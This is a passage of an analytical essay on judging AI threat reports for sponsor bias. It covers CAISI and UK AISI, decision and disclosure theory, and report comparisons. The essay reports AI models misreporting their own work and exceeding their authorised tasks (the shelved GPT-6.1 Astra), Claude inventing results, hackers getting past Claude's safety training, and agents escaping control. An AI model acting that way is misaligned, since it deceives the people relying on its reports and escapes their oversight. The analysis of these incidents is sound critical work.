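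The centre's leadership also became unstable. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributed this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason for his departure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The official who oversees the centre then became acting director.

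In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior staff would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's officials. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had reportedly helped to stop the centre's publications. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its research and still had no permanent head, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Some critics feared that the White House would alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry.

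This fear is reasonable, but the evidence for the industry's part in it is mixed. OpenAI, the developer with perhaps the most to lose from frank public reports, spent the summer asking the government to give CAISI more money and responsibility. It may have valued competent testing, or it may have preferred CAISI, a small civilian body with no legal power over it, to the security agencies that might replace CAISI. The Wall Street Journal's sources described the ban as part of a struggle among officials over who would control testing, which fits the facts better than the theory that it was a favour to industry.

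Politicians may also have had little need to distort the results. CAISI seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models only days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of both in June. Transformer reported that CAISI's work had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers and business leaders had fought over. If officials are going to ignore an evaluation, they have no reason to distort it, though they may still want to suppress it when it contradicts them.

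### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government also renamed UK AISI in February 2025, from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Like CAISI's duties, these changes determined before testing what the institute would look for.

Britain's AI Security Institute has different interests from CAISI. Britain has no developer to rival OpenAI or Anthropic, so British officials gain little from making American models look better than Chinese ones. But like any security body, the institute benefits when people are alarmed about threats. By Transformer's count, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It is also close to the government. Its chief technology officer is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence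 agency. However, the government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives it a reason to keep them happy.

The institute's daily work depends even more on the companies' cooperation, because the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the evaluators compared Kimi K3 with American models whose outer safeguards had been switched off. Customers can't get those versions, and the developers could stop providing them. An evaluator that relies on such access might, without being asked, soften a harsh finding or save it for a private meeting.

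UK AISI has nonetheless given developers unwelcome findings. Transformer noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The article was arguing for a stronger CAISI, but readers can check this claim against the system cards.

These findings are evidence of independence, though of a limited kind. A company that learns about a hole in its safeguards before a launch can fix it and cite the fix in its system card as proof of diligence. A public statement from the institute that the model shouldn't go on sale would harm the company far more.

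Evaluators face no such pressure with open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them without permission. CAISI tested DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models this way, and neither company could have withdrawn access in response to a bad review. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the strongest closed ones are American, so public criticism from evaluators in London and Washington would probably fall more heavily on Chinese models even if none of the evaluators cared who won the race.

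## How can a reader test a report for self-serving framing?

Few readers can rerun the tests behind a threat assessment, but they can estimate how likely the sponsor would have been to reach the same conclusion if it were false. The more likely that is, the less the report should change their minds.

### How far should a warning move belief?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and the developer then issues a warning. Suppose also that the developer would warn 95% of the time if the model were dangerous and, because alarm helps it raise money, 60% of the time if it were not. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous and prompt 285 warnings, and the other 700 would prompt 420. Only 285 of the 705 warnings would be correct, so the reader should raise her estimate from 30% to about 40%.

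A more careful developer might raise a false alarm about only 10% of harmless models. That would mean 70 false alarms, so 285 of 355 warnings would be right, and her estimate should rise to 80%.

The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the developer's skill at spotting danger. If the careful developer noticed only 70% of real dangers, its warning would still raise her estimate to 75%. She should therefore spend most of her effort asking how often this sponsor would have given the same warning about a harmless model.

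The same arithmetic applies when the alarmist developer gives no warning about a model. The reader's estimate that the model is dangerous should then fall from 30% to 5%, because the developer would almost certainly have warned of a real danger.

Repeated warnings are weaker evidence when they share a cause. A second, independent warning from the alarmist developer would raise the reader's estimate from 40% to 52%, but if the same fundraising drive prompted both warnings, her estimate should stay at 40%.

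### What can a sponsor convey by words alone?

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener can't verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows more than the person she advises and wants a somewhat different decision. In this model, she can credibly give only a rough indication of what she knows, and it gets more precise as their interests get closer.

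Suppose that danger runs from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that an official sets restrictions to match her estimate of it. A company reports the level of danger to her, but it wants restrictions 10 points stricter than the danger warrants, perhaps because they would burden its rivals. If she believed every number it reported, the company would add 10. Once she learned to subtract 10, it would start adding 20, and soon she could learn nothing from its numbers.

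The company can still report honestly if its message is less precise. Suppose it says "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above 30. The official takes each word to mean the midpoint of its range, about 15 for "low" and about 65 for "high". When the danger is exactly 30, the company wants her to act as if it were 40. Because 40 is halfway between 15 and 65, the company has no preference between the two words. It prefers "low" for any lower danger and "high" for any higher one, so it has no reason to lie.

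The company could credibly use up to seven grades if it wanted only 1 extra point of strictness, but nothing it said would be informative if it wanted 25 or more. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) covers the extremes, in which people with identical interests can tell each other everything and people with directly opposed interests can't tell each other anything informative.

A precise number that nobody can check deserves no more trust than a vague one. For example, Anthropic says AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the GTG-1002 spying campaign. Until it explains that figure, a cautious reader should take it to mean "most".

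In the model, the official knows which way the company is biased and by how much. But AI developers can gain from both alarm and calm, so she often has to guess.

### When is silence evidence?

The analysis changes if sponsors can hide facts but can't falsify them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman in this position, whose customers can verify whatever he tells them. Milgrom showed that the customers should suspect that anything the salesman withholds is bad for the product, which forces him to disclose everything.

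Suppose every developer runs the same safety test, scored from 1 to 10, and may publish its score or withhold it. Those with a 10 will publish. Readers then know that any developer withholding its score got 9 at most, so those with a 9 will publish to keep readers from assuming they scored lower. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by publishing.

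Milgrom's argument holds only if disclosure is free and readers can tell when someone is withholding something. Readers of AI reports often can't tell, because they don't know which tests the developer ran. Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, makes the general point that silence doesn't prove the news is as bad as possible when disclosure is costly or when the manager may have nothing to disclose.

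Inconclusive tests also make it easier for sponsors to hide bad results. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller with a bad test result stays quiet, and buyers can't distinguish him from sellers whose tests were inconclusive. Suppose half of all models are dangerous and developers publish only when a test shows that a model is safe. If the test gives a clear answer 80% of the time, 83% of the silent developers have dangerous models. If it gives one only 20% of the time, the figure is 56%, so a reader can infer little from their silence.

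Not disclosing a result can even be a sign of confidence. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study which found that the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings, while those rated a little lower did so to stand out from worse ones. A company with an excellent reputation might similarly skip a test.

Sponsors are sometimes just slow to disclose incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in September 2026 that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents involving its AI, according to Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Until a sponsor discloses an incident, outsiders can't tell whether it has had none or hasn't reported them yet.

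Milgrom also considered customers who can take in only a few facts, like most people who read a summary. The salesman then reports his most favourable facts, so customers should assume that the others are no better than the worst one he reported. If a developer ran ten tests and its summary gives three results, a reader should assume that the other seven results are no more flattering than the weakest of those three.

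DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro fits this rule, since CAISI found the model much further behind on several benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out. But DeepSeek didn't necessarily hide bad scores, and it couldn't have run CAISI's secret PortBench test.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Most AI threat reports contain some of each, so it helps to mark the claims that outsiders could show to be false.

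### Before opening the report

Before reading past the title, publisher and date, a reader should predict what the report will conclude if it serves the sponsor's interest. She should write down that conclusion, the audience with which it would help the sponsor, and what result would show that the prediction was wrong. For example, she might predict that CAISI will put a Chinese model far behind and call it expensive.

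Readers often make the mistake of listing only one interest, or of treating the note as proof that the interest had an effect. They also forget to list their own interests. A reader who owns shares in a rival, or has publicly called the company a fraud, should write that down too.

The note has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a critic thinks it is even odds that a company slants its pre-launch reports. If it does, 90% of those reports will be reassuring, and if it doesn't, 60% will be. A reassuring report should then raise his suspicion from 50% to 60%, and an alarming one should lower it to 20%. He expects a reassuring report 75% of the time, and the weighted average of his two possible conclusions is 50%, exactly where he began:

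0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

A reader's suspicion before seeing a result must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result raises his suspicion, the opposite result must lower it. A critic who would call a warning "hype" and a reassurance "a cover-up" becomes more suspicious either way, which is inconsistent.

The reader should also imagine the opposite of the main finding, then ask whether the sponsor would have published it just as prominently and what policy the sponsor would have recommended. If the sponsor would have withheld or played down the opposite result, she should assume a high false-alarm rate. If the sponsor would have recommended the same policy anyway, the finding isn't its real reason for the policy. For example, an official who wants export controls on chips can call them urgent if China is slightly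 behind in AI and say they are proven to work if it is far behind.

The answers are guesses about something that never happened, so the best evidence is whether the sponsor has published unwelcome results before. Readers can also easily be too cynical, since some policies make sense whatever the result. For example, a hospital should back up its files whether or not AI helps hackers.

### While reading it

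A reader can test the headline against the body by reading the methods and results first and writing her own one-sentence headline before she looks at the sponsor's. She can then check whether the sponsor's headline changes a unit or leaves out a condition or comparison.

The meaning of Anthropic's percentage changed in this way as others repeated it. Anthropic had applied the figure to the "tactical" work of the campaign, but SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the hackers had automated "80–90% of the intrusion lifecycle", which sounds like a share of the whole operation, including the choice of targets. Anthropic didn't write that sentence, and readers applying this test often wrongly blame sponsors for other people's headlines. They also often mistake simplification for deceit, though every headline has to leave something out. A headline can also accurately summarize a paper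 that is wrong, as it did with the ransomware paper from MIT Sloan.

A reader can also recalculate the main result against a different baseline. CAISI's table for V4 makes this easy. GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times V4's odds of solving a given task, but Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has only 3 times V4's odds, and V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks. V4 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini, though the difference is within the margin of error.

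The baseline should fit the question, because a reader who tries every baseline will eventually find one that gives the answer she wants. CAISI was right to use GPT-5.5 to measure the distance from the best American model. For the cost comparison, it ruled out American models that performed significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI stated this rule, so a reader can judge whether it is fair.

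Next, the reader should list the findings that hurt the sponsor and ask how easily the sponsor could have hidden them. CAISI's finding that V4 was usually cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini does well on this test. CAISI could have made V4 look expensive by quoting its list price for ordinary input, which was $1.74 per million tokens against $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini. Instead, it measured the total cost of solving tasks and included the result in its key findings.

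A sponsor can easily game this test by admitting a small fault to gain trust for a large claim. Readers also misjudge what counts as an admission. "Our model is frighteningly good at hacking" sounds like a confession but may attract investors. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had invented some of its results is a better example of an admission.

### After reading it

For each main claim, a reader can write down what a sceptical stranger would need to prove it wrong, then check whether the sponsor supplied it. CAISI listed the settings, software, chip type and token budget for its tests of V4, so anyone with enough money could repeat the public tests.

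The amount of detail can mislead. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 ran to 13 pages without a single indicator of compromise.

A strict reader may also dismiss a source that has good reasons for secrecy, or that is the only source available. Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* points out that only AI providers can see how attackers use their models, and argues that security teams who dismiss the providers' reports leave themselves unprepared. Forrester, a research and advisory company, agrees that the reports are marketing. It offers no data on how much harm the cynicism does, and it advises security managers to use the reports to win bigger budgets, so its own customers gain if people take them seriously. Its point about access is still right. A report that outsiders can't check may be the best evidence available, and a reader can give it some weight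 without believing its exact figures.

Scoring past forecasts takes the most work. The reader collects the sponsor's earlier predictions before checking how they turned out, and keeps those with a clear outcome and a deadline. If the sponsor gave probabilities, she can calculate a *Brier score*:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a company gave each of five dangers an 80% chance and two of them happened, it would score 0.40. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25.

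Sponsors rarely give probabilities, and much of what they write is too vague to score. In its post on GTG-1002, Anthropic referred to its earlier claims that AI's hacking abilities were doubling in six months and that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point". A reader can check the first claim against later measurements, but nobody can score the second.

People tend to remember a sponsor's famous mistakes and forget its dull successes, so collecting its past warnings should come first. They may also count a warning as false when the harm was avoided because others heeded it. But a decent track record would replace much of the guesswork in the opening example. If 40% of a sponsor's warnings of the same kind have proved right, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one is right.

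### Two reports compared

The table applies these tests to CAISI's May 2026 report on V4 and Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002.

| Test | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic on GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest, written down first | Showing that American AI is far ahead and better value | Showing that Claude is powerful and that Anthropic is vigilant |
| Opposite result | A near tie would have embarrassed the Commerce Department, which might have delayed it | Anthropic might have ignored a failed campaign, or published it as proof that its safeguards work |
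| Headline and body | "About 8 months" matches the overall estimate but hides near ties in science and mathematics | "AI-orchestrated" is fair for the hacking, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps |
| Other baselines | The gap shrinks or vanishes with weaker American models | Anthropic gave no baseline |
| Findings against interest | V4 was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks | Claude invented results, and hackers had got past its safety training |
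| Details others can check | Downloadable model, listed settings and mostly public tests, but PortBench is secret | No indicators of compromise and no method for the 80 to 90% |
| Forecasts | CAISI said the US lead tends to be roughly 8 months, which later models can test | Anthropic said weaker groups could "potentially" do the same, with no date or number |

CAISI does better, especially on baselines and checkable details, partly because anyone can download V4, whereas the evidence about a spying campaign is in private records. But Anthropic could have explained its percentage without exposing any victims.

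Turning the rows into a score out of seven would be a mistake, because one omission can affect several rows, and leaving out the method behind the central number matters more than a slightly generous headline.

The tests can also distinguish between reports from the same sponsor. NIST published CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek under the same government and official duties. That evaluation would do worse in the headline row because its claim about cost covered far more models than CAISI had compared.

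### Was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra a costly act?

A company's actions can be more convincing than its words if an insincere company wouldn't take the same actions. OpenAI provided a test of this idea on 28 September 2026, when it said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned October upgrade to its flagship model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with anyone.

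The decision had disadvantages for OpenAI. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, where it usually launches products and competes with Anthropic for customers. OpenAI also had to tell those customers that it had built a deceptive model.

But OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapped" suggests. It could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra revenue the upgrade would have brought. It had added two other GPT-6 models the week before and said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that the company hoped to build future models on the same base. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI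 Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Showing restraint was also good publicity for OpenAI that week. Siasat's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* reported that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on AI agents that had escaped control, and Florida's attorney general was suing OpenAI. Altman had also just endorsed calls for the industry to slow down.

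A desire for publicity better explains why OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra than why it shelved the model. The October launch plan seems to have become public through the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had dropped it, so the company could probably have postponed the launch without much attention, but its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave the newspaper an interview. Still, a company that only wanted applause could have found an easier way to get it than withholding a sound product and calling it deceptive. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* described it as rare for a major developer to shelve a model on safety grounds. If the publicity alone made that worthwhile, developers would presumably do it more often.

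OpenAI could also have had a commercial reason to withhold the model, apart from any publicity. A model that lies about whether it has finished a job is a bad product, and a company with no interest in public safety might withhold it to avoid angering customers. The decision is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI had found the faults it described, but weaker evidence that the model endangered the public or that OpenAI would put safety ahead of commercial interests when they conflict.

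The next release supports this narrower reading. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. It was also the company's first public model to reach "High" for self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, but by November it had released a model with dangerous abilities, so the earlier decision did not mean that it would hold such models back.

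Outsiders can't check whether the original faults are gone. Jain said GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the press accounts didn't name them. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing scores for GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on both evaluations.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI with taking its duties seriously but objected that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. Scrapping one model, though costly, doesn't answer that objection, because a company that can shelve a model on its own judgement can also release one.

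### Comparing many reports

Some kinds of sponsor influence show up only across many reports. A researcher can look for them by pairing each sponsor's score with an independent score for the same model on the same benchmark, and might find, for example, that the sponsor's score is higher in 10 of 12 pairs.

A *sign test* asks how often luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If neither side has an advantage, each pair is like the toss of a fair coin. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 66 have exactly 10 heads, 12 have 11 and one has 12. Doubling the total allows for equally lopsided results in favour of the independent group:

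p = 2 × (66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.04

Chance alone would therefore produce such a split about 4% of the time. The result is fragile, because p would be 0.15 if only 9 of the 12 pairs favoured the developer. The test would also often miss a real tilt towards developers. If developers come out ahead in 70% of all pairs, a sample of 12 has only about a 25% chance of including 10 or more that favour them.

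Even a convincing result wouldn't prove bias. Developers know which settings and instructions suit their model, so their scores could be both higher and more accurate. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in instructions, surrounding software and token budget. Differences like these could make 12 out of 12 pairs of scores favour the developers without anyone being biased. The pairs also wouldn't be independent, since one difference in method would affect them all.

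There are two ways to separate bias from skill. The independent group can rerun the tests with the developer's settings, and if the gap closes, elicitation explains it. A researcher can also sort the pairs of scores by which result the developer wanted. Self-interest should raise a developer's scores on coding tests, which attract customers, and lower them on hacking tests, which could delay a launch. Skill should raise scores on every test, so it can't explain why developers would score above outsiders on coding but below them on hacking. Anthropic's low scores on METR's research tasks in 2025 point towards self-interest, but they are one hand-picked case.

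Researchers can also have people grade the conclusions without knowing who paid for the work, as Lesser and colleagues did with articles about drinks. Two people grade each report separately, with the results and the conclusions on different sheets, and the researchers check how often the two graders agree. Hiding the sponsor is harder with AI reports, because an expert may recognise a company's style or benchmarks even with the names removed. Asking the graders to guess the sponsor would show how well the blinding worked. If they guess right most of the time, their grades may reflect what they think of the company.

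An analysis plan fixed in advance stops a sponsor from choosing its main outcome after seeing the data. The plan has to be public, dated, and detailed enough for a reader to spot departures from it. Some departures are sensible, as when Hong and colleagues found that too few novices had finished their tasks for the planned analysis to reveal much. A plan doesn't protect against a slanted design, because a sponsor can also commit to a convenient baseline in advance.

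The most thorough approach is to repeat the analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. For example, three ways of treating cheating, two harnesses, two baselines and two limits on the number of attempts give 24 results. METR did a small version of this when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a sponsor's headline figure is among the two most flattering of the 24, a reader has reason to ask why, since a random pick would land there only one time in 12. The sponsor may have a good reason, because the best method sometimes gives an extreme result. Critics can also abuse this approach by adding unreasonable combinations until the sponsor's figure looks extreme or the range looks too wide to be useful.

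### Which of these tests have researchers validated?

The mathematics is sound, but the answer depends on the reader's estimates, and nobody knows a company's false-alarm rate to the nearest 10 percentage points. The results on cheap talk and disclosure are proofs about idealised people, and real people don't always behave that way, as shown by the restaurants that didn't disclose their excellent hygiene.

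Blind coding has the best record in practice. Nutrition researchers have used it to find differences between sponsored and independent work, but the results apply to groups of articles and don't show which ones are biased.

Most published checklists don't test for self-serving framing. *Audit Cards* lists what evaluators should disclose, but a sponsor could disclose all of it and still write a misleading headline. Medical checklists of trial quality have been used for longer, but they did not detect the sponsor effect in the Cochrane review. Forrester's advice on reading AI companies' reports is untested opinion.

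No one appears to have validated the single-report tests for AI threat assessments. A validation study would need a few dozen old reports whose accuracy is now known, such as the missile-gap estimates and the ransomware paper. Readers who didn't know the outcomes would apply the tests, and the researchers would count how many misleading reports the readers caught and how many sound ones they wrongly flagged.

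The tests' usefulness depends on how often they flag sound reports as well as misleading ones. Suppose they flagged 80% of misleading reports and 40% of sound ones, and a quarter of all reports were misleading. Only 40% of the flagged reports would be misleading, so a reader who rejected every flagged report would usually be wrong. Until someone measures the real rates, a flag is a reason to examine a report's evidence more closely before deciding whether to believe it.

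## What separates legitimate advocacy from biased analysis?

An advocate tries to bring about a decision, and an analyst tries to find out what is true. Anthropic does both when it publishes tests of Claude's abilities and lobbies for laws about them. Combining the two isn't dishonest, but the analysis becomes biased when the decision someone wants changes what they report as true.

Suppose an official has to decide whether to restrict a new model that has probability p of being dangerous. Let A be the harm from restricting a harmless model, and M the harm from leaving a dangerous one alone. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, so she should restrict it when:

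p > A ÷ (A + M)

An official who thinks missing a danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act when the chance of danger is above 10%. An official who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait until it passes 50%. These two officials can agree that the chance is 30% and still recommend opposite policies without either being biased. They disagree about how bad each mistake is, and each can argue openly for her own view. But if the first official announced that the chance was 60% in order to win over the second, that would be biased analysis.

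### Douglas on the cost of being wrong

In practice it's hard to keep values out of p. The philosopher Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error long before anyone announces a conclusion. Her example is a set of studies in which researchers gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancer. Toxicologists disagreed about some of the slides. Someone who calls the borderline ones malignant will miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms, and the public will never hear about the choice. METR faced a similar choice when it decided how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

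In a later survey, *Values in Science*, Douglas distinguishes between two roles for values. In a *direct* role, a value is itself a reason for a choice, as when a scientist refuses to run a cruel experiment. In an *indirect* role, it helps to settle how much evidence is enough. Both are acceptable when scientists choose a topic or a method, but only the indirect role is acceptable when they interpret evidence. So a developer may demand stronger proof of safety because a mistake could kill people, but it may not treat its wish to sell a model as a reason to conclude that the model is safe.

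The philosopher Kevin Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, objected that this distinction is ambiguous. It could concern the logical role a value plays in an argument, or whether the consequences at stake are intended. Other critics pointed out that other people can't see a scientist's reasoning, and that sometimes the scientist can't either. This is a serious problem for outsiders who want to judge an AI company.

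Douglas replied that they can watch how the scientist responds to new evidence. If the evidence reduces the uncertainty but his claims don't change, he either cares about only one kind of mistake or is treating his wishes as evidence. She thinks either would be a reason not to rely on him.

In *Values, Bias and Replicability*, Sikorski (2024) objects more broadly that admitting social values into scientific judgement would also legitimise bias towards funders. A drug company could say it worries a great deal about wrongly rejecting a good drug, and so needs less proof that its own drug works. Douglas can answer that readers who weigh wrongly rejecting a drug against wrongly accepting one differently should ignore the company's conclusion, but they can do that only if the company states how it weighed these mistakes.

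AI researchers, for example, have disagreed about how much harm errors would do. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, September 2024) argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high evidentiary standard, because laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. This is a claim that A, in the formula above, is large.

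Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that A depends on the kind of rule. A ban on releasing certain models could be an expensive mistake. But if the government makes a company register a model that turns out to be harmless, the only harm is some unnecessary paperwork. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as that paperwork, registration is worth requiring whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. A lack of evidence can therefore be a reason both to delay the ban and to introduce the register, which would produce more evidence. The two groups disagreed less than this suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues had also said that transparency requirements would help and that a register might.

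### Wilholt on breaking the rules of the field

In *Bias and values in scientific research*, Torsten Wilholt (2009) accepted that not all outside influences can be separated from pure science, but argued that someone's preferences can still make research deficient. He considers research biased when it breaks the conventions of its field in a way that makes a preferred result more likely. The usual 5% significance level is one such convention. It's arbitrary, but because scientists share it, they can trust one another's results without knowing how willing each of them is to risk a false positive.

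His best-known example is research on bisphenol A, a chemical in plastics that imitates the hormone oestrogen. Some industry studies tested it on a strain of rat that hardly responds to oestrogen. The researchers didn't have to invent any data, but by the standards of their field the strain was a poor choice for detecting an effect.

One objection to Wilholt's account is that a convention can itself be bad, and a company that follows a bad one would count as unbiased however misleading its results. Another is that AI testing has few conventions to break, since evaluators haven't agreed on a harness, a number of attempts or a way of treating cheating. On Wilholt's account, OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra is still biased, because researchers in every field expect a comparison to use the same conditions on both sides. But the account gives little guidance on whether a developer should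 report one attempt or ten.

### Pielke on stealth advocacy

*The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the political scientist Roger Pielke, describes several roles an expert can take. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to the option she prefers, while an honest broker sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to others. Pielke thinks both are respectable, but he objects to the *stealth issue advocate*, who claims to be reporting only the science while using it to push one option.

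By this standard, Amodei's September 2026 call for the industry to slow down was open advocacy, because it was clearly not a neutral list of options. The withdrawn ransomware paper from MIT Sloan looks more like stealth advocacy, because it used the form of academic research to promote AI defences like those Safe Security sells.

Pielke's scheme relies on someone drawing up a fair list of options, but no list is neutral. An AI policy expert narrows the choice by leaving out either "stop building larger models" or "do nothing". It is also hard to tell a stealth advocate from an expert who sincerely believes that the science points to one policy.

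### Holman and Elliott on industry money

In their 2018 review of the philosophical literature, *The Promise and Perils of Industry-Funded Science*, Bennett Holman and Kevin Elliott did not treat all industry-funded research as tainted. Industry pays for most research and development, and much of it would not happen otherwise. In AI, only the developers could have run many of the tests.

The most troubling danger is that a company can bias a whole field without corrupting a single scientist, as happens in a model that Holman built with Justin Bruner. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five laboratories use methods that tend to favour a product, five use methods that don't, and each publishes one paper a year. If the company funds the first five so that each can publish two papers a year, ten of every fifteen papers will favour the product, though no scientist has changed her mind or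 her methods. Students will then join the more productive laboratories and learn their methods, which tilts the field further.

This account is more useful for assessing a field than for judging a single report, because each paper from those laboratories could be honest and well run. A reader also needs to know who didn't get funding. Sponsors can fund a method because it's more accurate, and that produces the same funding pattern as bias would.

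### The intelligence agencies' code

For judging a single document, a useful model is Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies. They adopted it in 2007, after they had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and revised it in 2015. The directive tells analysts not to shape their work to advocate a policy. It also requires them to:

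- describe the quality of their sources;
- separate evidence from assumptions and judgements;
- consider alternative explanations;
- explain any change from their earlier judgements.

Analysts also have to use probability terms with fixed meanings. "Likely" means 55 to 80%, for example, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. They have to distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the estimate, so "likely, with low confidence" does not mean "roughly even chance".

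AI developers would find this rule uncomfortable. In a June 2026 essay written to persuade, Amodei said that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful AI systems resemble nuclear materials more than cars. An intelligence analyst would have to say how likely that was, but the directive applies to analysis and doesn't cover persuasive essays like his.

The directive doesn't require an agency to disclose what it stands to gain. The US Air Force could have followed most of the directive's rules while giving high estimates of Soviet missiles and asking for money to match them.

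### Six criteria

These accounts suggest six criteria for a published claim. The criteria help a reader judge whether a report's writers behaved properly, while the earlier tests help her estimate how much to believe the report.

| Criterion | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| The interest is disclosed | Cohere's researchers named their employer when they criticised a leaderboard that ranked its models | Bommasani and colleagues listed their universities but not their companies |
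| Findings are separate from recommendations | CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek measured the model's lag and cost, and left policy to others | Commerce Secretary Lutnick used CAISI's 2025 scores to warn against relying on foreign AI, in the announcement of those scores |
| Contrary evidence is reported | Anthropic disclosed that Claude had invented results during the GTG-1002 attacks | Eric Hartford called DeepSeek "slightly worse" on some tests and left out its large deficit in hacking |
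| Confidence matches the evidence | METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and said that none was robust | OpenAI claimed "at most a mild uplift" from a study with about 25 people in each group |
| Rivals face the same standard | CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score | Semgrep scored Mythos with an AI judge and the other models with fixed rules |
| The claim could be shown wrong | Anthropic published hashes of its vulnerability reports and a deadline for releasing them | Anthropic said that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point" |

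Anthropic and CAISI appear in both columns because the criteria apply to particular claims. The criteria also don't establish motives, since a sincere person could fail all six and an insincere one could pass them with careful editing.

An open advocate can reasonably be more one-sided than an analyst. A barrister can leave out the other side's best arguments without misleading anyone, because the other side has a barrister too. This justification applies only if opponents have access to the evidence. When only a developer has the data, nobody else can supply what it leaves out, so it should report contrary evidence even in an essay that openly argues for a law.

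### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines *regulatory capture* as industry influence causing policy to go against the public interest. By this definition, a company that lobbies for a law that serves the public interest has not engaged in capture, nor has one that lobbies unsuccessfully for a law that harms it.

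The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. These were the channels of influence that came up most often:

| Channel | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
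| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding laboratories or supplying computing power |
| Managing information | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to well-known engineers and executives |
| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

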